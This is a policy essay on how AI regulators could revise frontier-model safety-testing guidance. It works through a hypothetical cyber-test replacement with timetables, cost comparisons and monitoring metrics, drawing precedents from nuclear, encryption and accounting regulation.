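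Publishing the reasons for a departure is harder in AI than in most industries. An explanation of why a biological test is unnecessary might reveal dangerous details, and there are so few developers that readers could often guess which one had asked. The Office could publish the condition for the departure, keep the evidence confidential, and have an outside reviewer confirm that the evidence supports the decision.

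Parrillo suggests that agencies work hardest to be flexible where guidance changes companies' behaviour most and where consistency is least needed. The Code's recommended test methods are a good candidate for flexibility, but the compute threshold for general-purpose models is a poor one because developers will want the same number to apply to everyone.

Departures can also show a regulator what to revise, as the American mine safety agency's 52 exceptions did. But they can delay a revision, because each one satisfies the company that was complaining most. The guidance then stays unchanged while most developers follow something else, and a newcomer that reads only the main text will build the wrong thing. POWER reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable" when he presented the proposals of July 2026. The NRC wants its regulations to let builders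 propose alternatives to fixed limits without asking for an exemption.

The AI Office could decide in advance that once three developers rely on the same departure from a clause, the clause goes on the next quarterly list of requirements that may need revising. When the regulator revises a clause, existing departures from it should also expire unless the new text allows them to continue.

### Updating developers' own frameworks

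A transition isn't complete until developers have changed their own safety frameworks, because those are the documents their staff follow. The Code requires signatories to give each update a version number and a date, record what changed and why, and send it to the AI Office within five business days. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. California requires large developers to publish the changed framework itself, with a justification.

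Neither text requires developers to update their frameworks whenever guidance changes. If a developer finishes its yearly review in February and new guidance applies from 1 March, its next scheduled review would be 11 months later. The Code requires an earlier review if the developer has reason to think its framework is inadequate, but the developer could argue that a change in guidance isn't such a reason. The regulator's notice of the revision should therefore set a deadline for updating frameworks.

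A developer also has to make the changes in the right order. If its engineers switch to the new cyber test to satisfy the AI Office while its published framework still describes the old one, the developer may be violating its own framework, for which California can impose a penalty. If it rewrites the framework first and claims to run a test that isn't ready, it may be making a misleading statement. It can avoid both problems by publishing a new framework that gives a start date for each new test and describes the old test as current until then.

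The framework should also list, for each model, the version of the guidance it was tested under and the date any legacy clause ends. An outside evaluator could then check an old model's status without asking the company.

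## One revision worked through, and how to tell whether compliance held

In this invented example, a regulator recommends a test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and twelve developers use it. Every new model now passes, so the test no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Five of the developers are in the middle of testing a new model when the regulator decides to revise its guidance.

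### The timetable

The duty to test for cyber risk stays the same, so the regulator treats the replacement as a change of method. It works back from the yearly application date of 1 March.

| Day | Date | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 September | The outside body lists the test as uninformative, and the regulator tells developers that a pass no longer counts as reassurance |
| 14 | 16 September | The regulator publishes a draft with a harder test |
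| 59 | 31 October | Comments close |
| 90 | 1 December | The regulator publishes the final text and its reply to comments |
| 180 | 1 March | The new test applies |

A developer that needs twelve weeks to rebuild its tests, like the company in the earlier example, would finish on day 174. The regulator has even less slack, because it can publish a draft on day 14 only if evaluators have already built and tried a replacement.

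The new test also has to be hard enough to last. At METR's estimated pace, time horizons would roughly triple between day 0 and day 180. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that one model has now completed every attack simulation that Britain's AI safety agency uses. But it completed the simulation of an attack on an industrial control system in only 3 of 10 attempts. If the regulator records the share of successful attempts instead of a simple pass, such a test can stay useful for longer. Newer tests also still distinguish between models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it published.

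### What each transition costs

Suppose a new test set-up costs each developer $3 million, and repeating an evaluation costs $2 million per model. The regulator could skip the transition period and apply the new test on day 90 to every model not yet released. Or it could keep the March date and add a legacy clause for tests already begun. As a compromise, it could keep the clause but require a short supplementary test of the five models, at an assumed $0.5 million each.

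| Transition | Twelve set-ups | Five models | Total | Evidence on the five models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate effect | $36m | $10m | $46m | The full new test |
| Legacy clause | $36m | $0m | $36m | A test known to be weak |
| Legacy clause with a short test | $36m | $2.5m | $38.5m | The weak test and a short check |

All three versions include the $36 million, so it shouldn't affect the choice. The regulator is deciding whether to spend up to $10 million on better evidence about five models.

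If the short test costs *s* million dollars per model, the middle course costs 36 + 5*s* million dollars. At $2 million per model, that equals the cost of immediate effect, so a more expensive short test is pointless. The break-even is lower if some models fail the short test and need the full one. If one of the five fails, the total with short tests at $0.5 million each rises to $40.5 million, and the break-even falls to $1.6 million per model.

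These sums leave out the harm that a weaker test fails to prevent. Suppose the short test would prevent 80% as much harm as the full test. If we count both the bills and the harm, the plain legacy clause is best when the full test would prevent less than about $0.6 million of expected harm per model. The short test is best from $0.6 million to $7.5 million, and a full repeat is best above that. A 1% chance of preventing a $1 billion attack is worth $10 million, so the regulator should require full repeats if it thinks a danger of that size is plausible.

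But if a new model earns about $14 million a day, as assumed earlier, delaying one model by a day would put more revenue at risk than all five repeated evaluations cost, though the developer would recover some of it later. Developers would therefore care much more about whether the extra test takes three days or six weeks than about its price.

The legacy clause should cover only tests that developers began before the draft appeared on day 14. Otherwise a developer could start an old test in November just to qualify. When NIST was replacing its encryption standard, *FIPS 140-3 Approved*, by the consultancy Corsec, listed early revalidation as one way for clients to "avoid the new requirements" and gain five more years under the old version.

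### A short test for the five models

The five developers already have transcripts of how their models solved the old tasks, and the regulator can use them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tested whether such transcripts still reveal how capable a model is once every model passes.

The researchers took tasks that the three best models of one half-year had all solved. They then tested methods for predicting how well 16 newer models did on harder tasks, using only those models' correct solutions to the easier ones. The most successful method had an AI judge compare pairs of transcripts, from new models and from older models of known ability. Its prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. This baseline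 is crude, but three other methods did not clearly beat it.

The judge did well in cybersecurity, although the researchers could test this only for late 2025 and early 2026. It often beat the baseline with only a third of each transcript. But hiding either the models' reasoning or their use of tools roughly quadrupled its error on cyber tasks, so developers would have to hand over both. The method failed badly in early 2025, when judges calibrated on older models underestimated the first reasoning models in science and mathematics.

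A sensible short test would therefore compare transcripts and include a few of the hardest new tasks. If a developer has trained its model in a substantially new way, the regulator should require the full test from the start.

### What to watch afterwards

By day 180 the regulator will want to know whether developers have changed their testing or only their documents. For comparison, it needs figures from before the draft's release, because developers may start changing their plans as soon as they read the draft. It should also publish the warning signs by day 90, so that it can't choose them later to suit the results. The thresholds below are suggestions for the invented case.

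| Measure | Baseline | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to adoption | The date each developer gives on day 90 for its first full run of the new test | Three developers miss their date by more than a month |
| Developers on each version | The plan for day 180: all twelve use the new test for new models, and five have one model left under the old version | A sixth developer claims the old version |
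| Departure requests | The quarterly average in the year before day 0 | Twice the average, or three requests about one clause |
| Questions about meaning | Questions in the first three months after the final text | No fall by the third quarter, or four developers ask about the same clause |
| Withdrawals from a code | The list of signatories on day 0 | Any withdrawal in which the developer cites the revision |
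| Postponed compliance spending | Contracts and hiring planned before day 14 | Two developers postpone work that the revision doesn't affect |
| Test quality | Outside evaluators' marks for a sample of old tests | Lower marks, even if adoption is on schedule |

Test quality matters most, because it is the only measure here that can directly show when a developer is complying only on paper. A developer could adopt the new test on time, ask no questions and still run it so carelessly that it finds nothing.

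### What regulators already collect

The AI Office could fill in much of this table from its own files. Framework updates from the Code's signatories would show when each developer says it switched. The Office knows who has signed the Code, and it could count the questions it receives. Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These could reveal poor tests that developers' reports leave out. The Office would still need new work to measure postponed spending and test quality, since nobody routinely sends it those figures.

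Other regulators publish similar counts. NIST's *Modules In Process* marks whether a laboratory is testing each encryption module against FIPS 140-2 or 140-3, which gives a rough share for each version. The share could be wrong because suppliers choose whether to appear on the list. The US Financial Accounting Standards Board reported in its *PIR Process Plans* that it had answered 79 technical inquiries about its credit losses standard since 2016. That number means little without a count of the companies affected or a figure for an earlier standard.

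Time to adoption is easy to misread. NIST began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020, but atsec's *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates* (2022) dates the first certificates to December 2022, about 27 months later. Suppliers weren't the only cause of the delay, since NIST was still reporting a "significant backlog" in its own reviews in June 2022. An AI regulator should therefore record separately how long developers take to prepare and how long they wait for evaluators or officials.

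The programme later issued interim certificates to shorten the queue. According to atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation*, these were valid for two years instead of five and gave less assurance, because reviewers had examined the modules less rigorously. Counting certificates alone would have shown faster adoption but not the less rigorous review.

### The reactor oversight change of 2000

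The closest published evaluation of a guidance change that used such measures comes from American nuclear power. In April 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, a much larger change than replacing one test. The process combines inspections with numerical indicators that plants calculate by following written guidance.

The NRC planned the evaluation early. According to the NRC's *ROP Performance Metrics*, its staff proposed in January 1999 to monitor the new process with objective measures and criteria set in advance. The agency then ran a six-month pilot at selected plants. A separate panel assessed the pilot (NRC, *Final Report of the Pilot Program Evaluation Panel*), and a second panel evaluated the first full year.

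The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Performance Metrics* reports the first year's results for the indicators. The agency counted questions about what the guidance meant together with errors in plants' reports. The total fell over the year, except for a jump in the last quarter of 2000. Staff traced the jump mainly to the guidance on one indicator, which covered how often safety equipment was out of service, and set up a working group with industry to fix that guidance. An AI regulator could find a badly worded passage in the same way by sorting questions by clause.

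But the NRC used the first year as the baseline, so it could show that confusion was declining but not that plants were less confused than under the old system. Much of its other evidence came from surveys of its own staff. The agency also said four quarters of data were too few to judge whether the indicators were stable, even though it was supervising a whole national industry.

The NRC did not keep up all of its measures. Its *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics* for 2013 lists seven new questions about the indicators, against a limit of 18, and one new departure from the agency's usual response to poor performance, against a limit of three. Every measure that depended on a survey was blank because the NRC had run no surveys that year. It had also skipped its audit of inspection reports because staff were busy with work such as inspections prompted by the Fukushima accident.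 The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Program* (2003) did at least require staff to list any measures they had not counted and explain why.

An AI regulator would probably lose the same kind of measure first. Counting questions takes minutes, but judging test quality takes skilled people, and after an incident the regulator would reassign them first to the investigation. The regulator could protect this work by paying outside evaluators in advance for a fixed number of reviews.

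### Why twelve developers give weak statistics

With twelve developers, each one is about 8% of the total. Even if none of them postpones any spending, the regulator can't conclude that the revision was harmless, because if every developer had a 22% chance of postponing, there would still be a 5% chance that none did.

Watching more measures doesn't solve this, and it adds false alarms. Suppose each of the seven measures has a 10% chance of reaching its warning level when nothing is wrong. If they vary independently, there is a 52% chance that at least one will reach it and a 15% chance that two or more will.

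In practice the measures are correlated, both with each other and across developers. Several developers may use the same law firm or outside evaluator, and all of them read the same news. If one evaluator falls behind, four developers may miss their deadlines.

The regulator should therefore treat a warning sign as a reason to call the developer, and learn what it can from each case. Under the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics and Data Trending* (2023), up to one departure a year counts as green, two or three as yellow and more than three as red, but staff review every departure whatever the colour. An AI regulator with only twelve developers to oversee could do the same for every late adoption, departure and withdrawal. Twenty reviews a year, at two days each, would take about eight person-weeks.

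### Staggered dates and comparisons abroad

Staggering the application date would give the regulator a comparison group. It could randomly choose six of the twelve developers, apply the new test to them on day 180 and to the other six on day 270, and compare the two groups in between. Suppose three developers postpone spending during those 90 days, and all three are in the early group. If the revision had no effect on who postponed, the chance that all three would be in that group is 1 in 11. If four developers postponed, the chance that all four would be in it is 1 in 33.

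That is decent evidence for such a small group, but the late group would know the new test was coming and might change its plans. Staggering also treats competitors differently and leaves six developers on a weak test for another three months. It makes more sense for something like a new reporting format than for a cyber test. For the cyber test, a regulator could run a smaller version of the NRC's pilot by asking two volunteers to try the draft before comments close.

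Comparisons across jurisdictions avoid some of these problems. If the EU revised its cyber test while California changed nothing, a regulator could check whether developers postponed work for the EU more than work for California. But most large developers operate in both places and use the same staff and tests, so the EU revision could also affect what they do for California.

Comparable data is also hard to find. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares AI policy in seven countries and the EU, but it scores only what official documents provide for and doesn't estimate whether enforcement works. A regulator could use the scores to find places with similar requirements, but it would have to collect compliance data there itself.

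Accounting offers a partial precedent, because the American and international boards reviewed closely related revenue standards at about the same time. The IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 15 Revenue from Contracts with Customers* concluded in September 2024 that the international standard was working as intended. The American board published its own review two months later. O'Bannon (2024) reports in *FASB Issues Post-Implementation Review Report for Its Revenue Recognition Standard* that the review drew on more than 2,200 people and organisations. Most of them thought the long-term benefits outweighed the costs. According to Accounting Today's *FASB reviews impact of revenue recognition standard*, the costs of the change were significant, especially in industries that had lost their industry-specific guidance.

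Each board was judging its own work, and neither review had a comparison group of companies that kept the old standard. But the finding about particular industries suggests that an AI regulator can compare developers that lost a lot of earlier work with those that lost little. If only the first group delays its spending, the revision is a likely cause.

### How developers could game the measures

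Once developers know what the regulator counts, they can improve the figures without improving their tests. For example, a developer could run the new test on a small old model to look like an early adopter. The regulator should count only the first full run on a model the developer plans to release.

Developers can manipulate the number of questions and departures the regulator records. They could send questions through a trade association to keep their own counts low, or send many questions to support a request for delay. The earlier suggestion that three similar departures should put a clause on the review list also gives three developers a reason to coordinate their requests. The regulator can limit this by recording which developers each question comes from and checking the evidence for each departure separately.

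Spending figures are the easiest to distort, because a developer can relabel ordinary security work as compliance or blame the revision for ending a project it had already dropped. Contracts signed before day 14 are better evidence than a manager's later account.

Developers can also leave out an unflattering result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on two older tests that the best models have nearly mastered. Near-mastery is a good reason to drop a test, but the paper adds that developers may also omit one because of its cost or to present a model favourably. In the invented case, developers should have to report every result from the old test until it formally lapses.

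Test quality is harder to fake if the regulator, rather than the developer, chooses the evaluators and randomly selects the transcripts they examine. Evaluators could still be lenient if they hope for later contracts, so two of them should mark some of the same transcripts without seeing each other's marks.

In *ROP Performance Metrics* (2000), the NRC planned to check for gaming directly by collecting inspectors' reports of unintended consequences and asking plants whether the indicators were leading to undesirable decisions. An AI regulator could ask the same question of evaluators and developers' safety staff, who would often notice such problems first.

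Regulators can also neglect what they find. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the evidence behind British regulation, reports in *From review to reform* (2026) that it has seen many reviews make a well-supported case for amending a regulation, only for nobody to act. It proposes making a named person responsible for each finding. In the invented case, the regulator could name that person on day 90 and require a published answer to every warning sign within 30 days, even if no change is needed.
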